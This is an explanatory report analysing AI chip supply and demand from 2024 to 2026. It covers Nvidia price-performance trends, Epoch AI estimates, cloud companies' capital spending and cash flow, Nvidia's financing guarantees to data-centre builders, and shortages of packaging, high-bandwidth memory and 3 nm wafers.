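At first, nearly all the growth came from higher spending. Most of the money went to the H100 and the closely related H200, which made up about 70% of spending in the first half of 2024. Buying more of the same chip doesn't raise the average performance per dollar unless its price falls, and by Epoch AI's figures the H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. From 2024, some spending also went to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, which lowered the average because it offered only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

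The jump came with Blackwell, Nvidia's next chip generation. A GB200 cost about 40% more than an H100 and did about 2.5 times as much work, so a dollar bought roughly 1.75 times as much compute. GB200s made up 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 47% in the next quarter. By the end of 2025, the GB200 and the newer GB300 together made up 79%, and the H100 and H200 only 1%. Average compute per dollar rose as quickly as buyers switched. Once nearly everyone has switched, it can't rise much further until another generation arrives or prices fall.

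### How the metric treats lower precision

Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and halving the number of bits (binary digits) used to store each number usually doubles the speed. If Epoch AI simply counted operations, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would look like a doubling of performance on the same chip. Epoch AI therefore multiplies the number of operations per second by the number of bits:

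*performance = operations per second × bits per number*

A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second gets the same score as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The 49% annual growth therefore leaves out the usual speed-up from lower precision, so companies that moved their models to 8-bit numbers gained more than the trend shows.

The correction works less well for Nvidia's GB300, which accounted for more than half of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's sales data count only 8-bit operations, and by that measure the B300 chip inside the GB300 is only as fast as the B200 inside the GB200. The GB300 costs about $43,000 and the GB200 about $37,000, so the newer chip is worse value by the same measure. In the price-performance data, it is about a third better value. The difference comes from 4-bit operations, which Nvidia made much faster in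 the GB300 without speeding up 8-bit ones.

Rating the GB300 at its 8-bit speed, with everything else unchanged, lowers the fitted growth in price-performance from 49% to about 40% a year. Buyers get the higher rate only if their models work well with 4-bit numbers.

Epoch AI assigns each chip one price for all quarters, except for the H100 and H200, so its data leave out any premium that buyers paid for the other chips during a shortage and any later discount. Because Epoch AI calculates the number of Nvidia chips from revenue and estimated prices, total spending on them is more certain than the number sold.

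### The growth of the total stock

Companies had bought AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. These chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Its older series, which covers only Nvidia chips, shows the stock growing by a factor of about 2.3 per year since 2019.

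Growth in sales of AI compute has slowed. In data from January 2026, Epoch AI found that the compute sold each quarter had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). In an October 2026 update, it found that sales grew roughly 6 times a year in 2023, when buyers rushed to get H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI doesn't find them statistically significant. They could reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet reported revenue from Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

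The stock of AI compute responds to sales with a delay. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, about 60% of all the compute ever sold will be less than a year old. Retiring old chips therefore barely affects the total, but a fall in sales would quickly slow its growth. The figures count chips when suppliers deliver them, so some of the newest may not be running yet.

### Why past growth does not identify the limit

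These records show which inputs grew, but not which one is scarce. Suppose a chip costs $10 and sales rise from 8 chips to 16 in a year. Spending doubles from $80 to $160 and price-performance stays flat, so spending accounts for all the growth. Two different situations could produce these same records. In the first, buyers' budgets doubled while factories had plenty of spare capacity, so another $10 would add compute. In the second, buyers had $500 all along, the seller kept the price at $10, and factories doubled their output, so another $10 would add none.

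Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's sales stayed at a little over one million chips a quarter from the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, while the compute in them rose about 2.9 times. All the growth came from more powerful chips. Chip production could still have been a constraint, because an input that can't grow contributes nothing to growth, however scarce it is. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory did limit the production of AI chips in 2025. Flat sales alone don't prove a shortage, though, since buyers may have wanted fewer chips once each one did more.

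How much of the growth came from more chips and how much from better ones depends partly on what counts as a chip. Each Blackwell chip contains two large logic dies, while the H100 has one. If we count dies instead of chips, Nvidia's output rose about 1.8 times over that year, and more than half of the growth in compute came from making more silicon.

Pilz and colleagues attribute the past growth of supercomputers mainly to a surge in investment, but they expect electricity to become the main constraint. Power demand had doubled every year in their data, so companies had evidently found enough electricity for the systems built until then. If the trend continued, the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and they doubt that a company could easily get this much at one site.

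The inputs also affect one another. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for better systems, which attract users and then more investment. Rising chip sales also paid for the research that improved the chips. If chips had not improved, companies would probably have spent less on them, so some of the growth credited to spending depended on better chips. Crediting spending with 70% of the growth therefore doesn't mean that 70% would have happened without better chips.

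Past rates are still useful for estimating how much a future limit would slow growth. If spending on chips stopped growing and price-performance kept improving at its recent pace, the compute sold each year would grow by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 annually. If the number of chips stopped growing instead, past gains in performance per chip suggest a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. Either would be a sharp slowdown from 2.5 times a year.

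## Whether buyers lack money or lack chips

Prices, profits and queues help show whether buyers lack money or chips, which sales figures alone can't do. In late 2026 they suggest that the market as a whole is short of chips, or at least of chips running in a data centre. Money limits some buyers, especially the smaller cloud companies, and most of the largest buyers now spend more than their businesses bring in.

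In the invented market, a shortage of chips raised prices and profits, while a shortage of money left factories idle until the price fell. In a real supply chain, the extra profit from a chip shortage can go to whichever stage of production is running at capacity, not only to the company that sells the finished chip.

Prices don't always rise in a shortage, though. A seller may keep its price down because it promised that price to customers, so its margin stays flat while the queue of buyers grows.

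### What chips cost to make and what buyers pay

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers spent about $52 billion on components for AI chips in 2025. That is 27% of the roughly $196 billion that buyers paid for AI chips, the sum of four quarterly figures from Epoch AI.

Differences in scope can't explain most of the gap between the two totals. The larger total includes chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon, and it counts chips sold, while the component total counts chips produced. Epoch AI's table groups the Chinese chips with AMD's and some of Google's, and leaving out that whole group would raise the component share only to 31%.

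The gap isn't all profit, but it means buyers would gain little from cheaper components alone. If components cost half as much and sellers passed on the whole saving, chips would cost about 13% less, and the same money would buy about 15% more of them, provided factories could make the extra chips.

Spending on components has grown faster than spending on chips. In 2024 the four designers spent about $22 billion on components, and buyers spent about $120 billion on chips (in 2025 dollars), so components accounted for 18% of chip spending. Over the following year, component spending rose 2.4-fold and chip spending 1.6-fold. Memory made up about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in component spending.

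| Component | Share of component spending, Q1 2024 | Share, Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Logic dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Other components | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

The ranges in brackets allow for error in each component's cost. If Epoch AI's estimate for memory is too high and all its others are too low, or the reverse, memory's share could have been anywhere from 42% to 62% in early 2024 and from 54% to 73% in late 2025. Those ranges overlap, so the rise is likely but not certain.

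Memory's share could have risen without a shortage, because newer chips use more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, 50% more than the B200. The behaviour of memory buyers is better evidence of scarcity. According to Epoch AI, all three HBM makers are effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the lithography machines. These offers suggest that large customers have money but can't get enough memory.

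### Nvidia's margin and its next prices

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia had a gross margin of 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion. A year earlier, the margin was 73.4% on about half the revenue. Nvidia's adjusted full-year margin fell from 75.5% in fiscal 2025 to 71.3% in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026. Nvidia's margin is very high, but it has fallen as well as risen, whereas in the simplest account of a shortage it would rise steadily.

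Nvidia has been absorbing higher component and manufacturing costs to honour the prices in existing orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The company expects its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter that ends in January 2027. It plans new prices for the following fiscal year, when it expects a margin of 72% to 73%. It hasn't said how much prices will change, or for which products.

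The fall in margin means production costs will rise from about 25 cents per dollar of sales to 28 or 29 cents. If costs then stayed at that level, a price rise of about 4% would bring the margin to the middle of the range Nvidia expects for the next year, but if costs kept rising, Nvidia would need a larger one. A 4% rise would barely slow the growth in performance per dollar, which has averaged about 49% a year.

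So far, the shortage seems to have benefited Nvidia's suppliers more than Nvidia, which fits the growing share of chip spending that goes to components. Nvidia's flat margin is therefore weak evidence against a shortage.

Nvidia's pricing plans are stronger evidence that chips are scarce. Its gross margin is 74.8%, so it could halve its prices and still have a margin of about 50%. If it had unsold chips and customers short of money, it would have good reason to cut prices, but it plans to raise them. The increase might just pass on higher costs, though, so what happens afterward will matter more. Selling every chip it can make would point to a chip shortage, while unsold stock or discounts would point to a shortage of money.

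Nvidia also says directly that it can't meet demand. Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive, told analysts in November 2026 that new American export controls would do little harm to the company's results, "with demand far exceeding supply", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. If enough buyers are waiting, Nvidia can lose some customers and sell the same chips to others.

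Nvidia's forecasts are consistent with this. In August, the company forecast 70% revenue growth for its next fiscal year and said that demand was growing by 100% (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). In November, it raised the forecast to 75%, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity. If only customers' budgets limited Nvidia's sales, more manufacturing capacity wouldn't increase them.

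Nvidia has an interest in describing demand as strong, and it has made similar claims for at least a year. In November 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that "cloud GPUs are sold out". But Nvidia has committed to buying about $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, so it would lose a lot of money if demand fell short.

### The cost of renting a chip

Companies that don't own AI chips can rent them by the hour. In a shortage, rental prices can rise faster than the prices in Nvidia's contracts.

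Between January and late October 2026, rental prices rose by 160% for Nvidia's H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Ornn Data figures published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. Older chips usually lose value as better ones arrive, so their rising rents suggest that users will take almost any chip that is running.

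Rents for most chips fell in the first quarter and began to recover in April and May, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). The drop suggests the rental market can loosen quickly.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower price, an H100 rented out every hour of the year would earn about $24,000, nearly the $26,000 that buyers paid for one in 2025.

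Newer chips rent for much more. By 28 November, the B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and the B300 for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rents for the H100 and H200 also rose that week. A B200 rented at this rate all year would earn about $83,000, more than twice its reported purchase price of $30,000 to $40,000. The owner also has to pay for servers, buildings and electricity, so much of this isn't profit. These rents are implied prices, so they may not be comparable with the October transaction index. Some B200 figures are for immediate use and others are for contracts of one or two years, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026).

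If most users were short of money, operators would have idle chips and would cut their rents to fill them. Rents have risen instead, which is good evidence that money does not limit users as a group. It is weaker evidence for a shortage of chips, because rent also covers the building and the power connection. A shortage of either could raise rents while finished chips sat in storage.

High rents also help explain why Nvidia's margin has stayed flat. A cloud company that receives a chip at a price agreed months earlier can rent it out at today's price, so much of the benefit of the shortage goes to whoever already has chips running.

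### The largest cloud companies

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spent $207 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $113 billion a year earlier. The quarterly figures below come from Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) and from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays *Financial Times* reporting. The plans for the year come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Free cash flow is the cash a company's business generates minus its capital expenditure. All figures are in billions of dollars.

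| Company | Capital expenditure, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 35 | −2.1 | 135–145 |

In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion. Fitzgerald attributes the cut to other companies delivering capacity late, so Microsoft had the money before it had the computing capacity. Business Standard reports that Google also cannot meet demand for its data centres, even though its cloud revenue more than doubled in a year.

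These companies have less spare cash than they used to. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* reports a Reuters analysis of the same four companies and Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026, their businesses generated $542.9 billion in cash, 29% more than a year earlier, while their capital expenditure doubled to $556.9 billion. This turned a surplus of $143.5 billion into a deficit of $14 billion, their first since 2011.

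The five companies freed up part of the money by cutting share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, so they can't get much more cash this way. They still paid $37 billion in dividends, which investors generally expect companies to maintain.

The rest must come from lenders and new investors. The five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion the same way.

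Investors have become less willing to accept this spending. After the companies reported their third-quarter results, the four largest lost about $900 billion in market value in one day. Alphabet's shares fell by 13%, though slower growth in its search business also contributed.

If cash from operations grew by another 29% and capital expenditure doubled again, the deficit over nine months would rise from $14 billion to more than $400 billion. Spending can't keep doubling each year without a lot of outside money. Bank of America forecasts a much smaller deficit for 2027. According to figures in LaC News24, it expects the large cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion and run a deficit of about $163 billion. Their own cash would still cover about 86% of the spending, and the deficit would be smaller than the amount the five companies borrowed in nine months of 2026.

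A lack of money hasn't yet stopped the largest buyers, but their spending now depends more on investors' confidence. Nesov argues that budgets will limit growth after 2028, but this could happen sooner if that confidence fades.

### AI labs and smaller cloud companies

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't have the cash flow of Amazon or Microsoft. When a lab rents space in a new data centre, the builder has to convince lenders that the lab will be able to pay the rent for many years.

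Nvidia's largest guarantee shows how difficult that can be. The developer SB Energy is building a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, which OpenAI will use under 20-year leases. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to back the project with guarantees of up to $105 billion. It also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy to support a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026).

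Nvidia's guarantees cover the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). According to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), a blog post based on company filings, Nvidia makes its main payment only if the tenant defaults and the landlord completes a series of notices and checks. Each guarantee takes effect when its building is ready for use, and Nvidia expects the first to take effect in the fiscal year that begins on 31 January 2028. By mid-November 2026, Nvidia hadn't paid anything under its guarantees.

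A guarantee can make a project possible even if the guarantor never has to pay, because it reduces what lenders stand to lose. The size of the guarantee Nvidia offered suggests that OpenAI's promise to pay rent wasn't enough to finance the campus on acceptable terms. Money may therefore limit how much computing OpenAI has in 2028, even if it is short of chips in 2026.

Smaller cloud companies, often called neoclouds, have the clearest shortage of money. They buy GPUs mostly with borrowed money and rent them to AI developers. *AI: Nvidia’s $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds, rose above 15% in October 2026. At that rate, a company would pay $1.5 billion a year in interest on every $10 billion of new debt. The News International's *Nvidia in talks to back Nscale's $45bn Anthropic deal* reports that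 neoclouds had been almost shut out of the bond market.

Nscale, a British neocloud, has a large customer for a data centre it plans to build in West Virginia but hasn't yet secured the money to build or equip it. In August, Anthropic signed a contract worth about $45 billion to use the 460-megawatt site, and it can leave if the financing isn't in place by a set deadline. Nscale lost $1 billion on revenue of $141 million in the first half of 2026. It had about 25,000 modern AI chips running in August and planned to install nearly 500,000, according to *Nvidia может поручиться за долги строителя дата-центра Anthropic на десятки миллиардов долларов* (2026). In November, Nvidia was discussing a guarantee for Nscale's debt.

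Lenders avoid these companies even though rents are rising. A lender needs the company to earn enough for years, and rents could fall once more chips are available, as they did in early 2026. Many neoclouds also depend on a few AI labs that are themselves short of cash. Lenders haven't refused everyone, though. Elon Musk said in October that SpaceX, which also builds AI data centres, had secured $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs.

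Nvidia has taken on much of the risk that lenders avoid. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* adds up Nvidia's support. Parekh breaks the total down into $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments, including promises to buy computing capacity, and over $7 billion of investments. By the end of October, Nvidia's maximum exposure under guarantees alone was $118 billion, including the $105 billion for Ohio.

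These arrangements weaken Nvidia's claim that demand exceeds supply, because some of the demand exists only while Nvidia helps pay for it. Critics call this "circular dealmaking", according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026). Kress said in November that Nvidia would put suppliers first, be more selective about supporting customers, and concentrate that support on land, power and buildings. These priorities suggest that Nvidia worries more about getting components than about finding buyers, though they could also reflect caution about risky loans.

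### When a lack of credit would reduce the number of chips sold

A shortage of money among smaller buyers changes only who gets the chips, as long as the remaining orders cover every chip factories can make. Suppose factories can make 8 chips, companies with plenty of cash want 7, and smaller companies want 4 on credit. If the smaller companies lose half their credit, orders fall from 11 to 9 and all 8 chips still sell. If they lose all of it, orders fall to 7 and one chip goes unsold.

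Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of how large a loss of credit the real market could absorb. In the quarter to October, the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, according to Tom's Hardware. A group that includes neoclouds and industrial companies bought $47.5 billion. If that group bought a quarter less, the large cloud companies would have to buy about 20% more to make up for it. Their purchases had just grown 23% in one quarter, so an increase of this size is possible if they have enough powered data centres ready.

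A larger loss would be much harder to replace. Purchases by the group that includes neoclouds rose 195% in a year, compared with 71% for the large cloud companies. The large companies may also have less to spend just when neoclouds lose access to credit, since both groups' shares fell in October as investors questioned the returns on AI data centres.

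## Which parts of chip production are sold out

In late 2026, AI chip designers can't get as much as they want of any of the three main inputs: advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 3 nm logic wafers. In 2025 the main shortages were of packaging and memory. A supplier is sold out when it has promised all its output for some period to customers, though that output may still be growing quickly. TSMC doesn't disclose how many wafers it makes at each process node or how much packaging it can do, so most figures are analysts' estimates.

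### How Epoch AI estimates who uses what

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which compares what Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used with what the world produced.

Epoch AI starts with the number of chips each company sold in a quarter. It then adds chips the company made but didn't sell, which it infers from the value of the inventory in the company's accounts. For early 2025, this adds 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia couldn't sell after the US tightened its export rules in April.

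The next step converts chips into materials. For logic wafers the formula is:

*wafers used = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)*

Suppose a wafer has room for the dies of 30 chips, 70% of the dies work, and 95% of the finished packages pass their tests. Each wafer then yields about 20 good chips, so a million chips take about 50,000 wafers. Epoch AI does a similar calculation for packaging, and measures memory in dollars by multiplying each chip's gigabytes by an estimated price per gigabyte.

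Epoch AI then shifts this use back from the date of sale to the date of production. It assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafers about 10 weeks before a chip is sold and starts packaging about 8 weeks before. It therefore assigns two-thirds of the packaging for chips sold in one quarter to the previous quarter and one-third to the quarter of sale.

Epoch AI estimates the supply of wafers and memory from company revenue. TSMC reports how much of its revenue comes from each process node, and Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3 nm wafers. At $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at these nodes, so the world total is about 445,000. For memory, Epoch AI divides one maker's HBM revenue by that maker's estimated share of the market. For example, if a company with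 a fifth of the market earns $2 billion, the whole market is worth $10 billion.

Nearly all of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the shares, and repeats the process many times. The median result is the estimate, and the central 90% of results give its range. In about 5% of the runs, the four companies used more memory over the whole of 2025 than the world produced. This is impossible, so some combinations of plausible inputs must be wrong.

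Epoch AI has published slightly different results for 2025:

| Input | Headline estimate | Detailed method |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | about 87% |
| HBM | over 90% | about 90% |
| Advanced logic wafers (3–5 nm) | about 12% | about 10% |

Much of the difference probably comes from which period Epoch AI counts as 2025 supply. Its headline estimate covers a period that begins in late 2024, when factories were making less, and puts packaging supply at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. The detailed method implies about 640,000. By that method, the four companies used roughly 560,000 wafers, which is 87% of the larger supply estimate and about 93% of the smaller one.

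Epoch AI's counts of TSMC's 3 nm wafers are 4% to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis. An error of this size would hardly matter for logic. If the true supply of logic wafers were 10% lower, the four companies' share would rise only from 10% to 11%. The same error in packaging would raise their share from 87% to 97%, meaning the packaging lines would be nearly full instead of having some room.

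### What a large or small share means

Logic wafers were a less strict limit than packaging in 2024 and 2025 because AI companies could outbid other customers for them. The four designers used only 11% of advanced logic wafers, so they could have doubled their supply if other customers had given up about one wafer in eight. But they already used 90% of packaging capacity, and taking the rest would have increased their supply by only 11%.

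A large share is harder to interpret because it can rise when other buyers leave. The four designers took about 64% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2024 and 85% in the first quarter of 2025, but their purchases rose only from about $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion. Most of the change in share came from Chinese companies, which had stockpiled HBM before American export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung alone shipped them around 7 million stacks that month. Purchases by everyone outside the four then fell from about $2.7 billion to $0.9 billion. If those purchases had stayed the same, the four designers' share would have risen only to about 68%.

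The supply that Epoch AI can't assign to the four designers may have gone to other chip companies or sat unused, or Epoch AI may have underestimated what the four used. If the four took 84% of packaging, the other 16% wasn't necessarily idle.

### Packaging was the first shortage

The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's detailed method show packaging and memory moving in opposite directions:

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Their share of HBM |
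|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging capacity was tightest in the winter of 2024 to 2025. TSMC then expanded it from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later. The four designers' share fell to 83% by the second quarter of 2025.

The average combines two kinds of CoWoS. Nvidia's Blackwell chips need a newer version, CoWoS-L, which connects several large dies. According to industry reports cited by Epoch AI, CoWoS-L stayed scarce in mid-2025 while stocks of the older version, CoWoS-S, built up. Spare capacity in one version doesn't automatically help a customer who needs the other.

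Packaging was scarce again by the summer of 2026. In July, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts, "Our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He was answering a question about EMIB-T, a competing technology from Intel, which he welcomed because customers who could get their chips packaged elsewhere would buy more wafers from TSMC. Wei was describing his own company's business, but his statement is fairly convincing because a company with idle packaging lines would have little reason to welcome a rival.

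TSMC sounded more relaxed about capacity in October. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* reports that TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said demand for CoWoS remained strong and the company would ensure enough capacity. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that Wei also hinted TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel's packaging and then couldn't get enough of it. TSMC couldn't easily do so if every line were full, so it may have found spare capacity by then, or it may expect more in 2027, when Intel's customers plan to increase production.

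Larger packages will use up some of any new capacity. Engineers measure package size in reticles, and one reticle is the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC already makes CoWoS packages of 5.5 reticles, and more than 98% of them work, according to the Chinese-language article *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周). TSMC plans 14-reticle packages for 2028, with room for up to 20 stacks of HBM. Each would take up about two and a half times as much area, so the same number of wafers would produce far fewer packages.

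### Memory became the tightest part in 2025

The loss of Chinese buyers explains most of the jump in the four designers' share of HBM at the start of 2025, but not the share's further rise that year. Between the first and last quarters, the designers' use of HBM roughly doubled, from $5.6 billion to $10.9 billion, while the world's supply grew by about 70%.

Nvidia accounted for most of the increase. Its use of HBM nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, and its share of the market rose from 46% to 69%. Its newer chips also needed more memory.

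Epoch AI's figures include HBM that Nvidia bought but hadn't yet put into chips. Using the middle values of Epoch AI's assumptions, this added about $1 billion to HBM purchases in the last quarter of 2025, or 9% of that quarter's supply. Without it, the four designers' share would have been about 88% instead of 97%. Companies often stockpile a part because they expect it to run short, so these purchases are a sign of scarcity, but they also make demand look higher than current chip production requires.

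Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 finished H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, which is harder to reconcile with the shortage argument. That was more than half a quarter's output at that year's rate of sales, and each chip had 141 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI, citing Reuters for the figure, says Nvidia probably meant to sell them in China once the US allowed it. Nvidia could have offered them elsewhere, so buyers outside China may not have wanted this older chip badly enough at the time. The steep rise in the H200's rental price during 2026 suggests that they wanted it much more later.

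All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were effectively sold out by May 2026, when Epoch AI wrote that the shortage was expected to last through 2027. Their order books are better evidence of a shortage than market shares are.

Profits in the memory business are also consistent with a shortage. In TSMC's July call, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 67.7%. A company with a 44% margin would reach 86% if its prices quadrupled and its production costs stayed the same, so a steep rise in prices explains a margin this high more easily than cheaper production does. However, the 86% figure covers the company's whole business, not just HBM.

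Memory makers can produce more HBM by using wafers that would otherwise become ordinary memory, the kind in phones and PCs. But HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, and its next generation, HBM4, could take nearly four times as much, according to SemiAnalysis estimates in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. If the comparison is per gigabyte and other costs are equal, a gigabyte of HBM has to sell for three or four times as much as a gigabyte of ordinary memory to be as profitable per wafer. When ordinary memory becomes more expensive, as it did in 2026, AI companies have to pay more for HBM to keep their share of the wafers.

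### 3 nm wafers joined the shortage in 2026

Advanced logic became a hard limit when most new AI chips moved to the same process node. Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips use TSMC's 5 nm family, which includes the node TSMC sells as 4 nm. In 2026, Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and v8, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X all use N3, TSMC's 3 nm process. Epoch AI estimates that Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than those four companies combined.

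SemiAnalysis estimates that AI accounts for just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and forecasts that this will rise to 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder.

The jump from Epoch AI's 11% to SemiAnalysis's 60% exaggerates the change, because the 11% is a share of all wafers from 3 to 5 nm, while the 60% is a share of 3 nm wafers only. In late 2025, 3 nm wafers made up about 41% of the larger group. If AI had used 60% of those and no 5 nm wafers, its share of the whole group would have been about 25%. The true share in 2026 is probably higher, since Blackwell chips still use the older node. AI's share of advanced logic has therefore at least doubled.

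As AI companies' share of TSMC's 3 nm wafers grows, they have less to gain from outbidding other customers. If TSMC's output stayed fixed, buyers with 60% of the wafers could increase their supply by at most two-thirds, and buyers with 86% by at most 16%. So by 2027, AI companies will depend on new production for 3 nm wafers almost as much as they already do for packaging and memory.

For now, some of the wafers used for phones could still go to AI chips. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the N3 wafers that go into smartphones would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. The memory shortage frees some logic wafers for AI, because expensive memory raises the price of phones and reduces demand for them.

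But those wafers are useful only with more HBM. If each extra Rubin needed 288 gigabytes, as a B300 does, 700,000 of them would need about 200 million gigabytes. HBM takes nearly four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making that much would displace close to 800 million gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for about 65 million phones with 12 gigabytes each.

TSMC's results only partly support the idea that phone makers are giving up wafer capacity. Its smartphone revenue fell by 4% in the second quarter of 2026 but rose by 10% in the third, according to the Chinese-language transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. Phone makers may have moved from 3 nm to TSMC's new 2 nm process, which would free 3 nm wafers without reducing what they spend. The 2 nm share of wafer revenue rose from 3% to 8% over the same period.

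AI companies also compete with one another for these wafers. AI agents need more ordinary processors (CPUs) alongside the AI chips, and many CPUs are made on the same advanced nodes. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to divide its wafers among the different kinds of processor. An AI company with plenty of money may still have to wait, because TSMC doesn't simply sell to the highest bidder.

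Wei similarly said that TSMC wouldn't suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers couldn't survive that. A shortage of wafers therefore leads to longer waits and rationing more than to higher margins for TSMC. Its margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4% between the second and third quarters, while its new 2 nm production lines were starting up.

TSMC's behaviour suggests that 3 nm capacity is short, even though its price hasn't risen steeply. TSMC doesn't usually add capacity to a node that has reached its planned size, but it is now building more 3 nm factories and converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. If wafer revenue grew in line with TSMC's total, its 3 nm revenue rose by about 28% in the third quarter, while its 5 nm revenue stayed almost flat. The conversions also take capacity away from AI, because Blackwell chips need the 5 nm equipment.

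SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to run its N3 process at more than 100% of normal capacity in the second half of 2026. This is possible because TSMC can send wafers to other factories for some of the steps. SemiAnalysis didn't expect TSMC to meet demand in full for at least two years.

### Three shortages at once

When several inputs are nearly sold out, increasing the supply of only one adds few chips. Suppose there are enough logic wafers for 100 chips, enough packaging for 102 and enough memory for 105. Ten per cent more logic would add only 2 chips, because packaging would then run out. Ten per cent more of all three would add 10.

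It is uncertain which part of chip production is scarcest in 2026. Wei said that packaging limited his customers' growth, Epoch AI called memory heavily constrained, and SemiAnalysis pointed to 3 nm wafers. All three could be right, because customers may be short of different things. A company with plenty of memory may still be waiting for packaging, for example. In 2025, Nvidia used 69% of the world's HBM and 59% of its CoWoS packaging, which left its rivals 31% of the memory and 41% of the packaging.

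### TSMC's own estimate of the gap

Customers tend to ask for more than they will need. If three cloud companies each expect to win half of the same market, they will together order 50% more chips than that market needs. Wei made this point in July, saying that every customer told him the truth but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand. It also checks the progress of its customers' data centres, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

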